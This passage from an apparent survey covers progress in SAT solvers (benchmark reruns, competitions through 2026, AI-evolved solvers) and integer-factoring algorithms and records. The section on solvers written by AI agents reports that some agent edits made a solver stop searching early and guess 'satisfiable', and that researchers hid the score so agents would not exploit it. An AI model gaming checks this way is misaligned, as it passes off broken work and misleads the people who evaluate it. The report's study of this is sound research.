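| c6288 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 | over 3,000 |

Between 1994 and 1996, the solving time for two of these instances fell from over the time limit to a fraction of a second, a speedup of at least 14,000 times for one and 300,000 times for the other. It is unclear which machines produced these times, but two years of better hardware could explain only a tiny part of the drop. A second table, from 2010, compares named solvers on nine instances. The drop in that table comes between POSIT, a backtracking solver from 1994, and GRASP, so it coincides with the arrival of clause learning.

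Marques-Silva chose the instances to illustrate how fast SAT solvers had improved. Selecting formulas that used to be impossible and are now trivial will produce a table full of huge speedups, even if solving times for most formulas in the collection hardly changed. Later reruns by Biere and colleagues suggest how strong this effect can be. On 5,355 formulas from past competitions, with a limit of 5,000 seconds, POSIT solved 865 and GRASP solved 795. Many of those formulas are much larger than anything the two solvers were built for, so this isn't a fair test of GRASP in 1996 either. But clause learning in its first form clearly didn't make formulas in general thousands of times easier to solve.

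The 3,000-second time limit can also hide progress. The 1994 solver might have needed 3,001 seconds on pret150_25, or three million. If solvers had been improving steadily for years above the limit, the table would show no change until the time dropped below 3,000 seconds. Later progress is hard to see too, because a program that takes 0.01 seconds has almost no room left to improve. Together, these effects confine the visible change to one or two columns.

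However, they don't account for all of the jump, which was real for some formulas. The 1994 solver did finish bf1355-638, in half an hour, and the 1996 solver was about 16,000 times faster. In the 2010 table, POSIT took 311 seconds on the same instance and GRASP took 0.02, again a factor of about 16,000. On ssa2670-136, the other instance with a complete row, the speedup over the same two years was 34-fold.

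The later solvers in the 2010 table show much smaller changes in speed. The 2003 version of MiniSat took more than a tenth of a second each to solve five of the nine instances. PicoSAT, from 2008, was faster on three of those five and slower on two, always by less than a factor of ten. Two other instances were not solved by any solver in the table.

### Old solvers on a new machine, and the reverse

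Competition results and Marques-Silva's times don't cleanly separate the effect of better solvers from that of faster hardware. Fichte and colleagues' Time Leap Challenge, whose averages illustrated how the two interact, compared a team of old solvers on a new computer with a team of recent solvers on an old one. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III, and the new one had a 3 GHz Xeon. Each run could use at most 512 megabytes of memory on either machine, so the new computer's 128 gigabytes gave it no direct advantage.

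Fichte and colleagues used an existing set of formulas, which its compilers had sampled by difficulty from the 2009 and 2012 competitions. The oldest public collection was too easy for modern solvers, which finished almost everything in under a second, and many recent competition formulas were too large to run on the old computer.

| Formulas solved, out of 200 | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
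| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| At least one of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| At least one of the three recent solvers | 124 | 198 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that progress in algorithms had "at least as much impact" as progress in hardware. They based this on comparing the recent solvers on the old machine with the old solvers on the new one. The recent solvers had a modest lead, solving 94 formulas on average to the old solvers' 80. When each recent solver is paired with each old one, the recent solver solved more formulas in eight of the nine pairs, though in one of them by a single formula. But the two groups tied at 124 if a formula counts as solved when any solver in the group solves it.

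The lead also depends on which solvers count as old. Fichte and colleagues considered an early MiniSat for the team of old solvers but left it out because it was the youngest candidate. They tested MiniSat's 2008 version separately, and it solved 84 formulas on the old machine and 178 on the new one. With that version, the team of old solvers would have won easily, but the software would have been only about a decade old.

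MiniSat's result suggests that most of the algorithmic gain on this set came within about four years. On the new machine, no competition solver from before 2005 solved more than 93 formulas. MiniSat, with code from 2008, solved 178, and the solvers from 2016 and 2019 solved between 188 and 195. Later solvers could improve only slightly on MiniSat's total because it left only 22 formulas unsolved.

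Fichte and colleagues also ran a family of solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to illustrate the methods of different periods. Knuth wrote them all in the same style and without tricks for particular hardware, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of the method. His plain backtracking solver solved 6 formulas on the old machine and 4 on the new one, even though the new machine was faster. His clause-learning solver, which uses a newer method, solved 31 on the old machine and 98 on the new one.

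Biere, who wrote CaDiCaL and Kissat, and three co-authors called the experiment "bogus", mainly because it didn't check the answers. Their paper *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unsatisfiable formula that zChaff reports as satisfiable within a tenth of a second, without making a single decision. GRASP makes the same mistake. They found nine such contradictions in the old solvers' results on the new machine. Notes on earlier reruns in JKU's *Winners of the SAT Competition from 2002* also describe a 2002 version of zChaff that reported unsatisfiable formulas as satisfiable even after repairs.

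Removing the old solvers' wrong answers would strengthen the case for algorithms. Removing nine would lower their average only from 80 to 77, but that count excludes formulas that only zChaff solved, so the true correction may be larger. In an extended version with more old solvers, Fichte and colleagues again found the two teams close together, with recent solvers on the old machine slightly ahead.

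### Reruns of the competition winners

Biere and colleagues wrote *The SAT Museum* to refute a different claim, that SAT solving had seen no major performance breakthrough in close to two decades. Marques-Silva had argued this in a 2019 talk, as had Karem Sakallah, GRASP's other designer, in 2023. Biere and colleagues collected nearly every competition winner since 2002, the winner of a small 1992 competition and a few historically important solvers such as GRASP. They ran them all on the same 2.1 GHz processors, with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds, using formulas from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

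Much of the work was getting the old solvers to run again. Several download links no longer worked, and some authors had to search their old computers for the code. The patches that made old solvers compile and fixed their bugs came to almost 10,000 lines. Once patched, no two solvers contradicted each other on any formula.

Biere and colleagues later added more solvers and formulas, including the set of 5,355 from the competition's 2022 anniversary track. The table gives the number of formulas that a selection of the solvers finished:

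| Solver | 2011 set (300) | 2022 set (400) | Anniversary set (5,355) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1997) | 35 | 7 | 795 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 | 1,715 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 | 2,142 |
| SatElite with MiniSat (2005) | 156 | 148 | 2,598 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 | 3,027 |
| Glucose (2011) | 212 | 191 | 3,214 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 | 3,470 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 | 3,570 |
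| MapleSat19 (2019) | 235 | 245 | 3,703 |
| Kissat (2020) | 242 | 276 | 3,886 |
| Kissat variant (2022) | 249 | 281 | 3,930 |

Newer solvers nearly always solve more formulas than older ones. The 2022 winner solved almost twice as many formulas from the 2022 set as the 2005 winner did, so solvers improved after the mid-2000s.

Biere and colleagues conclude that yearly improvement is mostly slow, with a jump every three to five years. They set no threshold for a jump, and the size of each improvement in the table depends on the set of formulas. Kissat, the 2020 winner, solved 31 more formulas in the 2022 set than MapleSat19, the 2019 winner. That gain equals about six years of progress at the average pace since 2008. The gain was worth three years on the anniversary set and less than two on the 2011 set. With a threshold of three years, Kissat would be a clear jump on the 2022 set, a borderline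 case on the anniversary set and not a jump on the 2011 set.

Most of the improvement between 2003 and 2005 seems to come from MiniSat's search itself, although Biere and colleagues link the first big jump to the introduction of preprocessing, which simplifies the formula before the search. On the 2022 set, a 2005 entry that used MiniSat without the SatElite preprocessor solved 135 formulas, compared with 148 for MiniSat with SatElite and 77 for BerkMin. On the 2020 and 2021 sets, MiniSat alone solved more than the combination did. The two entries may contain slightly different versions of MiniSat. Biere and colleagues left the full analysis of causes to later work.

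There are good reasons to suspect that the reruns favour new solvers. All four co-authors organise the competition or take part in it, as they point out. Developers train their solvers on the formulas of past competitions. Old code also fails on modern formulas. On 102 of the 400 formulas in the 2022 set, siege stopped without an answer well before the time limit. These failures come from limits in how the program was written, and are little evidence of how well it searches.

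Laurent Simon, a co-designer of Glucose, suspected that recent competitions select formulas that favour recent solvers, and suggested that the 2011 set might not show the same progress. Biere and colleagues found that it does. The 2022 solver solved 37 more formulas than Glucose's 2011 version on the 2011 set, and 90 more on the 2022 set. But Glucose had left far fewer of the 2011 formulas unsolved, and on both sets the gain was a little over 40 percent of the number it had left.

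Evidence from other uses of SAT solvers is less favourable. A MaxSAT program looks for the assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible by repeatedly calling a SAT solver on slightly different formulas. Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 in this role and found no improvement over MiniSat except on two families of problems, as Biere and colleagues acknowledge. In a later experiment with another kind of repeated solving, CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Evidently, only some of the progress on competition formulas carries over to other tasks.

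The two sides partly mean different things by a breakthrough. Sakallah and Marques-Silva are right that nothing since 2001 has replaced clause learning, which is still the central method in every recent winner. Biere and colleagues are also right that the solvers built around it kept improving, and by a lot in total. This second point matters more for judging how lumpy progress is, because those gains came mostly in modest steps, over two decades without a new central method.

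### Competitions since 2023

The winner of the 2023 competition, a version of CaDiCaL that adds new variables to shorten the formula, solved 285 of that year's 400 formulas. The 2022 winner solved 232 of them when Biere and colleagues reran it. On the 2022 formulas, though, the older solver did better, solving 281 to the newer one's 272. The plain 2019 version of CaDiCaL solved 256 of the 2023 formulas, more than any of the three Kissat winners that came after it.

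Competitors must submit formulas, and in 2023 several teams apparently submitted ones that suited their own techniques. Biere and colleagues asked whether this had caused a large bias. The reversal suggests that it did, or at least that one year's results aren't enough to establish a jump.

Under the current rules, given in SAT Competition's *Benchmarks*, each team in the main track submits 20 new formulas. At least ten of them must take MiniSat, a solver from 2008, longer than a minute, and the team's own solver must be able to finish those within an hour. The rule keeps out pointless formulas, but it also selects at least half of each team's formulas for being slow for MiniSat and solvable by the new solver. Comparing old and new solvers on such a set will tend to overstate progress.

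The official ranking depends on running time as well as the number of formulas solved. The organisers average each solver's running times and count each timeout as 10,000 seconds (twice the time limit), so lower scores are better. In 2024 a new version of Kissat won all three main categories. *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*, a page by Biere's group at the University of Freiburg, describes the runners-up as far behind although they descended from earlier Kissat versions. On satisfiable formulas, Kissat led mostly because it was faster. The official results in Heule, Iser and colleagues (2024), *SAT Competition 2024*, show that it solved 153 with a score of 1,271, while the second-placed solver solved 152 with a score of 1,668.

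The 2025 winner was another descendant of Kissat, AE-Kissat-MAB, by a team around Hang Ding. It solved 327 of 400 formulas, ahead of Biere's own entry with 321 and a third Kissat variant with 317, according to Codel, Fazekas and colleagues (2025), *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*. It won because it solved more satisfiable formulas than Biere's entry, 173 against 163, though it solved slightly fewer unsatisfiable ones. The competition had also moved to computers with 30 gigabytes of memory, down from the 128 developers were used to, and several runs crashed on very large formulas.

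In 2026 the winner of the main track combined Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that looks for symmetries. If swapping two variables leaves a formula unchanged, a solver needs to search only one of the two mirror-image cases. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a post by SAtRes, a research group that also competed, reports that the combination solved 276 formulas. The formulas and the machines were both new, and SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* gave the number of formulas only as 300 to 600, so this total doesn't mean that solvers got worse after 2025.

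The 2026 results allow a comparison between better methods and more computers. SAtRes entered Mallob, a system that runs many solvers at once and lets them share learned clauses. It solved 300 formulas on 32 cores, within 1,000 seconds each, and 301 on 800 cores, within 200 seconds each. The 800-core setting allows up to 32 times as much computation per formula as the main track. With it, Mallob solved 25 more formulas than the main-track winner, with a time limit one twenty-fifth as long. The extra computation greatly shortened the wait but added only 9 percent to the number of formulas solved.

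### Solvers that AI systems wrote

Some of the recent improvement has come from language models. The first projects let a model rewrite individual rules inside a solver, such as the one for choosing the next variable. Solvers produced by AutoSAT, a project by Sun and colleagues, beat MiniSat and tuned versions of it on 12 of 19 collections of formulas, and beat Kissat, a much stronger solver, on 4. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) describes a successor, AutoModSAT. Its developers first split a solver into separate modules, because models do poorly when every part of the code depends on every other. AutoModSAT was faster than the solver it started from and faster than leading human-written solvers on several collections, even when those solvers' parameters were tuned for the task.

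SATLUTION goes further by letting AI agents change the entire program. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on Anthropic's Claude models the code of five solvers from the 2024 competition. In each cycle, one agent planned a change and another wrote it. The system then checked that the new solver gave correct answers with valid proofs, ran it on all 400 formulas from 2024, and reported the results to the agents. A full test took about an hour on 800 computing nodes.

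The agents needed close supervision. In 20 trial cycles without written rules, seven attempts failed and eight produced much slower solvers. Some edits made the solver stop searching early and guess that the formula was satisfiable. Yu and colleagues wrote rules against such shortcuts, and the agents extended the rules after each failure. The researchers also withheld the official competition score for the first 33 cycles so that the agents would not learn to exploit it.

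The decisive test used the 2025 formulas, which had not been used to evolve the solvers. On the same machines, the three best evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 400 formulas, while the 2025 gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331. (Both medallists did slightly better than in the official results because the machines were different.) The best evolved solver therefore beat the human winner by 13 formulas. On the 2022 set, Kissat solved 31 more formulas than the 2019 winner, and the next two years of human work added 5 more. The 13-formula margin may be slightly inflated, because Yu and colleagues picked the best solvers from a large family after testing, whereas human teams must name their entries in advance.

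The evolved solvers still belong to the Kissat line and rely on clause learning. Their performance on the 2024 formulas rose quickly during the first five to ten cycles, mostly because the agents combined the strengths of the five original programs, and then more slowly. The agents also adjusted how the solver switches between strategies, added symmetry breaking and stored the watched literals more compactly. The solvers overtook the human winner of 2025 on the 2024 formulas after about 50 cycles, and Yu and colleagues stopped after 70. By then the agents had added more than 10,000 lines of code, so entangled that nobody could measure what any single change contributed.

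## How factoring algorithms work and how their costs grow

With the best factoring methods, the running time depends almost entirely on the length of the number, and a short formula describes how that time grows. Researchers can therefore compare methods even at sizes nobody has reached. SAT solvers have to be tested on large collections of formulas, because nobody can reliably predict how long a solver will take on a new one.

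The obvious way to factor a number N is to divide it by each prime (2, 3, 5 and so on) up to the square root of N. For a product of two 125-digit primes, this takes more than 10¹²⁰ divisions. Numbers like this are used as public keys in RSA, an encryption system from 1977, and anyone who can factor a key can read the messages it protects. Faster methods find the factors indirectly.

### Two squares with the same remainder

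Suppose X² and Y² leave the same remainder on division by N. Then N divides X² − Y², which equals (X − Y)(X + Y). If N divides neither bracket, each bracket contains only some of N's prime factors. The greatest common divisor of X − Y and N is then a factor of N other than 1 and N, and a computer can find it almost instantly even for huge numbers.

To factor 1649, start with the squares just above it:

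| x | x² − 1649 | Prime factors |
|---|---|---|
| 41 | 32 | 2⁵ |
| 42 | 115 | 5 · 23 |
| 43 | 200 | 2³ · 5² |

None of the differences is a square, but the product of two of them is, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80². So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by 1,649. Since 41 × 43 = 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649, X can be 114 and Y can be 80. Then X − Y = 34, and the greatest common divisor of 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives 1,649 = 17 × 97.

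Some pairs fail because N divides one of the brackets. When N is a product of two odd primes, a typical square has four square roots modulo N, and two of them, Y and −Y, give pairs that fail. About half of all pairs therefore work, and when one fails, the program tries another.

The difference 115 was no help because its prime factor 23 would have to appear again to form part of a square. The useful numbers are *smooth*, meaning that all their prime factors lie below a chosen bound. Programs search for many smooth numbers, a step called *relation collection*, and then use linear algebra to choose which ones to multiply.

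Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2021), in *Factoring RSA-240 and computing discrete logarithms in a 240-digit prime field*, illustrate the linear algebra with N = 2021. For each smooth difference, write 1 under a prime that appears an odd number of times and 0 under one that appears an even number of times:

| x | x² − 2021 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 95 = 5 · 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
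| 49 | 380 = 2² · 5 · 19 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 61 | 1,700 = 2² · 5² · 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A product is a square when every column of the chosen rows has an even sum. The first two rows meet this condition, since 95 × 380 = 190², and they give the factorization 2021 = 43 × 47. Once there are more rows than primes, some set of rows must meet the condition. Raising the bound makes smooth numbers more common, but it also increases the number of primes, so the program needs more relations and must solve a larger system.

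### From continued fractions to the quadratic sieve

Short numbers are more likely to be smooth than long ones. Much of the history of factoring therefore consists of finding shorter numbers to test, or ways to test them with less computation.

In 1975 Morrison and Brillhart published a factorization of the 39-digit number 2¹²⁸ + 1 by the continued fraction method. The method generates fractions P/Q that are very close to √N for the size of their denominators, so P² − NQ² is always smaller than 2√N in absolute value. For N = 1649, the fractions include 40/1 and 203/5. The square of 40 is 49 less than 1649, and the square of 203 is 16 less than 25 × 1649. Multiplying −49 by −16 gives 784 = 28², which again leads to 17 × 97. The method's weakness is that the differences follow no convenient pattern, so the program has to try dividing each one by every prime on its list.

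Carl Pomerance's *quadratic sieve*, from 1982, removes most of these divisions. It returns to the differences x² − N for consecutive values of x, because their divisibility follows a regular pattern. For 1649, the difference is a multiple of 5 when x is 42 or 43, and at every fifth value after each of those. The program can mark these positions in a long array, then do the same for the other primes. Positions with enough marks probably hold smooth numbers. The differences are somewhat longer than in the continued fraction method, but testing each one takes far less work.

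### The running-time formula

Number theorists describe the time these methods take with the expression

L_N[a, c] = exp(c (ln N)^a (ln ln N)^(1−a))

If a is 0, this equals (ln N)^c, a power of the number of digits, which computer scientists regard as efficient. If a is 1, it equals N^c, and doubling the number of digits squares the time. For the methods here, a is between 0 and 1. As N grows, a has the most influence on the time, but c matters a great deal at any particular size.

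A rough calculation gives the values for the quadratic sieve. The chance that a number of size z has no prime factor above B is about u^(−u), where u = ln z / ln B. The differences are roughly √N in size. If B is L_N[1/2, β], the program must examine about L_N[1/2, 1/(4β)] differences to find one relation. It needs about B relations, so collecting them takes L_N[1/2, β + 1/(4β)] steps. This is smallest when β = 1/2, which gives L_N[1/2, 1]. The linear algebra takes about B² steps, which is also L_N[1/2, 1].

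Without the sieve, each difference would require about B trial divisions. The total would become L_N[1/2, 2β + 1/(4β)], and the best possible c would be √2. Sieving therefore lowered c from √2 to 1 and left a unchanged. (Boudot and colleagues' slides print √2 beside the quadratic sieve itself, but Lee and Venkatesan (2018), in *Rigorous Analysis of a Randomised Number Field Sieve*, give 1.)

### The number field sieve

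The *number field sieve* lowered a from 1/2 to 1/3. Mathematicians first developed it for numbers of a special form, and Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance described the general version in 1993. The sieve replaces each number about half as long as N with two much shorter numbers, both of which must be smooth.

The simplest way to set it up is to write N in some base m. In base 11, for instance, 1649 = 11³ + 2 · 11² + 6 · 11 + 10, so the polynomial f(x) = x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 equals 1649 when x is 11. The program then tries pairs of small whole numbers a and b (unrelated to the a in the running-time formula) and calculates

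a − 11b and a³ + 2a²b + 6ab² + 10b³

With a = −1 and b = 1, these are −12 and 5. Both are smooth, so the pair gives a relation.

The second number describes how a − bα factors, where α is a root of f. Adding α to the fractions gives a larger number system called a number field. Because f(11) is a multiple of N, any equation between whole-number combinations of powers of α still holds modulo N when 11 replaces α. The program looks for a set of pairs (a, b) for which the product of the a − 11b is a square and the product of the a − bα is a square in the number field. Replacing α with 11 then gives two ordinary squares that have the same remainder when divided by N.

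Numbers in the field don't always factor uniquely into primes, so the method needs extra checks and a more complicated final step. Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) report in *Comparing the Difficulty of Factorization and Discrete Logarithm* that the steps after the linear algebra take negligible time compared with the rest. Their factorization of a 240-digit number illustrates the method's advantage. The square root of that number has 120 digits, while the coefficients of their two polynomials have at most 45. The numbers to test are longer than the coefficients because they also depend on a and b, but two medium-length numbers are much more likely to both be smooth than one very long one.

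### What longer numbers cost

For the general number field sieve, a is 1/3 and c is the cube root of 64/9, about 1.923. The table shows each method's time at several sizes, calculated from its formula, relative to its own time at 829 bits. Teams have factored general numbers of up to 896 bits, and 2,048 bits is a standard size for RSA keys.

| Bits | Decimal digits | Number field sieve | Quadratic sieve |
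|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 250 | 1 | 1 |
| 862 | 260 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 896 | 270 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 1,024 | 309 | 200 | 2,500 |
| 2,048 | 617 | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |

In this range, adding ten digits to a number multiplies the work of the number field sieve by about 2.6. The invented rule used earlier, in which ten extra digits made a number ten times harder to factor, therefore greatly overstated the growth. The multiplier also shrinks slowly as numbers get longer.

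The formulas leave out a lower-order term in the exponent, which shrinks as N grows but is still large at practical sizes. In their slides, Boudot and colleagues had to divide the formula's result by about 3,800 to match the work their 240-digit factorization took. Ratios between nearby sizes are more reliable than absolute estimates. If the exponent were 5 percent too high throughout, the estimate at 829 bits would be too high by a factor of about 15, but the ratio between 862 and 829 bits would be off by only 5 percent. The figure for 2,048 bits is a long extrapolation and could easily be off by a factor of several.

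The formulas also show why the method with better growth loses on small numbers. Setting them equal gives ln N / ln ln N = (64/9)², or about 50.6, which happens at around 124 digits. Below that length the quadratic sieve is faster. In practice the switch comes at about 100 digits, according to the same slides. The formulas give the following algorithmic gain from replacing the quadratic sieve with the number field sieve on the same machine:

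| Decimal digits | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.07 |
| 124 | 1 |
| 200 | 30 |
| 250 | 265 |
| 309 | 3,400 |

The missing terms make these figures inexact, but the pattern is reliable. The number field sieve was the largest theoretical advance in practical factoring since the 1970s, yet it saved no computation at the point where it began to overtake the older method. Lee and Venkatesan place that point in the mid-1990s, several years after the idea appeared. The advantage then grew as people tried to factor longer numbers. A series of factoring records could therefore look smooth even though the underlying method had changed completely.

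### Improvements that leave the exponent alone

The general number field sieve has kept the same values of a and c since the early 1990s. Lee and Venkatesan list a variant with c = 1.902, but by the formula it would save less than half the work at 829 bits. Most practical gains since then have come from reducing the work in each stage, which the formula doesn't reflect. Boudot and colleagues point out that its lower-order term is imprecise enough to hide any speedup that is only a power of ln N.

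The choice of polynomials is one source of such gains. Many pairs of polynomials work for a given N, but some produce smooth numbers more often than others. For their 240-digit number, Boudot and colleagues spent about 76 of the roughly 1,000 core-years searching for a good pair. They required one coefficient to be divisible by 110,880, which makes the numbers produced more likely to be divisible by 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. They then ranked the candidates with a quick score and ran short trial sieves on the best 40. The trials were worthwhile because the score is imperfect. In a parallel computation on a different problem, the pair with the highest score yielded 10 percent fewer relations than the pair they chose.

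*Lattice sieving* improves relation collection, the stage that takes the most computation. The program picks a medium-sized prime q and considers only pairs (a, b) for which q divides one of the two numbers computed from a and b. These pairs form a regular grid, so the program can list them directly. Dividing out q leaves a smaller number, which is more likely to be smooth. After searching the part of the grid where a and b are small, the program moves on to another q.

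Boudot and colleagues also tested numbers in batches. A program can multiply all the primes on its list into one product and use greatest common divisors to extract the smooth part of many candidates at once. Specialists had known about this method for some time, but nobody had used it in a record factorization of a general number.

The linear algebra also has shortcuts. A record computation may collect billions of relations, but each involves only a few of the primes, so nearly all the entries in the table are zero. A preliminary step called filtering combines rows to make the table much smaller while keeping most entries zero. The best settings for one stage depend on the others, because a choice that speeds up sieving can produce a larger table. Boudot and colleagues wrote a simulator that predicted the table's size, so they could compare settings before starting a run.

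A related problem gives some idea of the combined effect of such changes. The number field sieve can also compute discrete logarithms, which underlie another family of encryption systems, with the same running-time formula. Boudot and colleagues collected the relations for a 795-bit problem in 25 percent less time than another team had reported for a 768-bit problem in 2016, on similar hardware. The formula predicts about 2.25 times as much work for the longer number. Relation collection had therefore become roughly three times more efficient in about four years, with no change in a or c. This is one comparison between two teams, so it can't establish a yearly rate.

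### Proofs about running time

The usual analysis of the number field sieve assumes that the numbers it tests are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size. Experience supports this, but nobody has proved it. Until recently, the methods with proven running times were much slower in theory. Lenstra and Pomerance (1992) set the best proven bound for a randomised algorithm, L_N[1/2, 1]. In 2018 Lee and Venkatesan proved that a randomised version of the number field sieve finds pairs of squares in time L_N[1/3, c] for some constant c, but they had only evidence, not a proof, that these pairs lead to factors.

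On November 25, 2026, Google Research posted a paper that closes this gap. Cogentic, a team of AI agents built on the Gemini 4 model, produced it without help from mathematicians. The paper analyses a new algorithm, as Cook (2026) explains in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, although BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) describes it as a proof about the existing number field sieve. The algorithm's random choices affect how long it runs but never whether the answer is right. Its proven expected running time is L_N[1/3, c], with c below 105.

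The exponent a now matches that of the number field sieve, but the constant, 105, is so large that the bound is useless in practice. For an 829-bit number, L_N[1/3, 105] is far larger than the number of steps needed to try every possible divisor. According to the formulas, the new bound is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers longer than about 18 trillion digits. The algorithm might run faster than its bound, but nobody has a reason to prefer it to the ordinary sieve.

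A second Google paper is about factoring algorithms that make no random choices. The best proven time for these had been about N^(1/5), or about 10⁵⁰ steps for a 250-digit number. David Harvey proved that result, and Gao and Feng (2025), in *On Factoring and Power Divisor Problems via Rank-3 Lattices*, still cited it as the state of the art in December 2025. Yang (2026), in the Chinese-language report *Google Research Releases Six Mathematics Papers Completed by AI*, describes Google's result as the first proven subexponential time for such algorithms.

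Four weeks earlier, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026, with Isaac Rudich) had presented a similar result, a computer-checked proof that the time needed eventually falls below every fixed positive power of N as N grows. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 produced the ideas and the proof, which adapts a counting technique from work posted less than a day before. That work had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard SAT is in the worst case. Like Google's papers, the note did not make any actual factorization faster.

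### Whether anything faster exists

In late November 2026 a rumour spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor on ordinary computers. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) traced much of the excitement to an Anthropic paper on lattice problems, which underlie some newer encryption systems, rather than factoring. The paper's algorithm also needs a quantum computer. Quantum computers could factor quickly too, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994, but nobody has built one large enough. Aaronson could not rule out unpublished discoveries. *Your Bank Account Remains Secure* (Recht, 2026), posted the same day, describes factoring as still one of the few problems of its type without a known efficient algorithm.

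Factoring has improved at particular sizes. Earlier that month, Google DeepMind's AI agents and cryptographers working with them found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. On December 1, 2026, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* still used the number field sieve as its benchmark and attributed that year's record factorizations to running the same sieve on graphics processors.

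## Factoring records from the 1970s to 2026

Most factoring records since the early 1990s come from a list of test numbers that RSA Laboratories published in March 1991. Each number is the product of two secret primes. The company offered prizes of up to $200,000 and ended the contest in 2007, but people have kept factoring the numbers. Names up to RSA-500 give the length in decimal digits, while RSA-576, RSA-768 and RSA-896 give it in bits. RSA-129 is older than the list and comes from a 1977 magazine column.

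| Date | Number | Digits | Method | Reported computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1970 | 2¹²⁸ + 1 | 39 | Continued fractions | – |
| June 1993 | RSA-120 | 120 | Quadratic sieve | 835 MIPS-years |
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | Quadratic sieve | 5,000 MIPS-years |
| April 1996 | RSA-130 | 130 | Number field sieve | 500 MIPS-years (sieving only) |
| February 1999 | RSA-140 | 140 | Number field sieve | 2,000 MIPS-years |
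| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 155 | Number field sieve | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| December 2003 | RSA-576 | 174 | Number field sieve | – |
| May 2005 | RSA-200 | 200 | Number field sieve | 75 computer-years |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | Number field sieve | almost 2,000 core-years |
| December 2019 | RSA-240 | 240 | Number field sieve | 953 core-years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | Number field sieve | 2,700 core-years |
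| September 3, 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 13.5 GPU-years |
| September 19, 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | Number field sieve on GPUs | 30 GPU-years |

A MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions per second. The figures for 2005 and 2009 refer to a 2.2 GHz Opteron processor, and those for 2019 and 2020 to a newer 2.1 GHz Xeon. A GPU-year is the work one graphics processor does in a year.

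Morrison and Brillhart factored 2¹²⁸ + 1 in September 1970 but did not publish the result until 1975. The table leaves out some short-lived records. According to *Integer Factoring Records*, a 176-digit number held the record for one week in May 2005 before RSA-200, which is 24 digits longer, replaced it.

### Digits per year

Grace's summary gives the rate of 5.5 digits a year for the previous two decades, but the calculation in the body of the survey covers a longer period, from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits. (RSA-768, the record when Grace wrote, has 232.) The rate varies a lot between shorter periods:

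| Period | Digits gained | Digits per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 1970 to April 1994 | 90 | 3.8 |
| April 1994 to August 1999 | 26 | 4.9 |
| August 1999 to December 2009 | 77 | 7.5 |
| December 2009 to February 2020 | 18 | 1.8 |
| February 2020 to September 2026 | 20 | 3.0 |
| Whole series | 231 | 4.1 |

Between 1970 and 2009 the record rose by an average of 4.9 digits a year, somewhat less than Grace's figure. That figure doesn't closely match the average for any of the shorter periods either. Grace's survey appeared midway through a ten-year period without a new record.

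The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve as the record method between 1994 and 1996, but the change is only slightly visible in the digit counts. The record went from 129 digits to 130, and its growth rate rose from 3.8 digits a year before April 1994 to 4.9 over the next five years.

The amount of computation shows the change much more clearly. RSA-129 took about 5,000 MIPS-years with the quadratic sieve. Two years later, the sieving for RSA-130, a slightly longer number, took about 500 MIPS-years with the number field sieve. The RSA-130 team used the better method mainly to save computation, not to factor a much longer number. Both figures are estimates, and the second leaves out 67.5 hours of linear algebra on a Cray supercomputer, so the tenfold saving is approximate. It is larger than the running-time formulas predict, since they give nearly equal times for the two methods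 at 130 digits. In practice, the number field sieve becomes the faster method for shorter numbers than the formulas predict.

By 1999 the gain was larger. RSA-155 took 8,000 MIPS-years, only 1.6 times as much as RSA-129, although it has 26 more digits. The older method, the quadratic sieve, would have taken about 107 times as long with those extra digits, according to its formula. The algorithmic gain between 1994 and 1999, measured at 155 digits, was roughly 70-fold. Some of it came from Brian Murphy and Peter Montgomery's better way of choosing polynomials. The pair of polynomials used for RSA-155 produced about 13.5 times as many relations as a random choice would have.

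Over the next ten years, the record rose by 7.5 digits a year, up from 4.9 in the previous five years, but the algorithms improved only about tenfold, compared with about 70-fold in the earlier period. RSA-768 is about 6,000 times as hard to factor as RSA-155, according to the number field sieve's formula. Grace used a rough conversion in which one year on a 1 GHz processor equals 1,000 MIPS-years. By that measure, RSA-768 took about 550 times as much computation as RSA-155, which leaves an algorithmic gain of about 11. Grace suspected that the conversion somewhat undervalues the newer processors, and correcting for this would make the gain smaller. The gain would still differ clearly from that of the earlier period even if the conversion had a large error.

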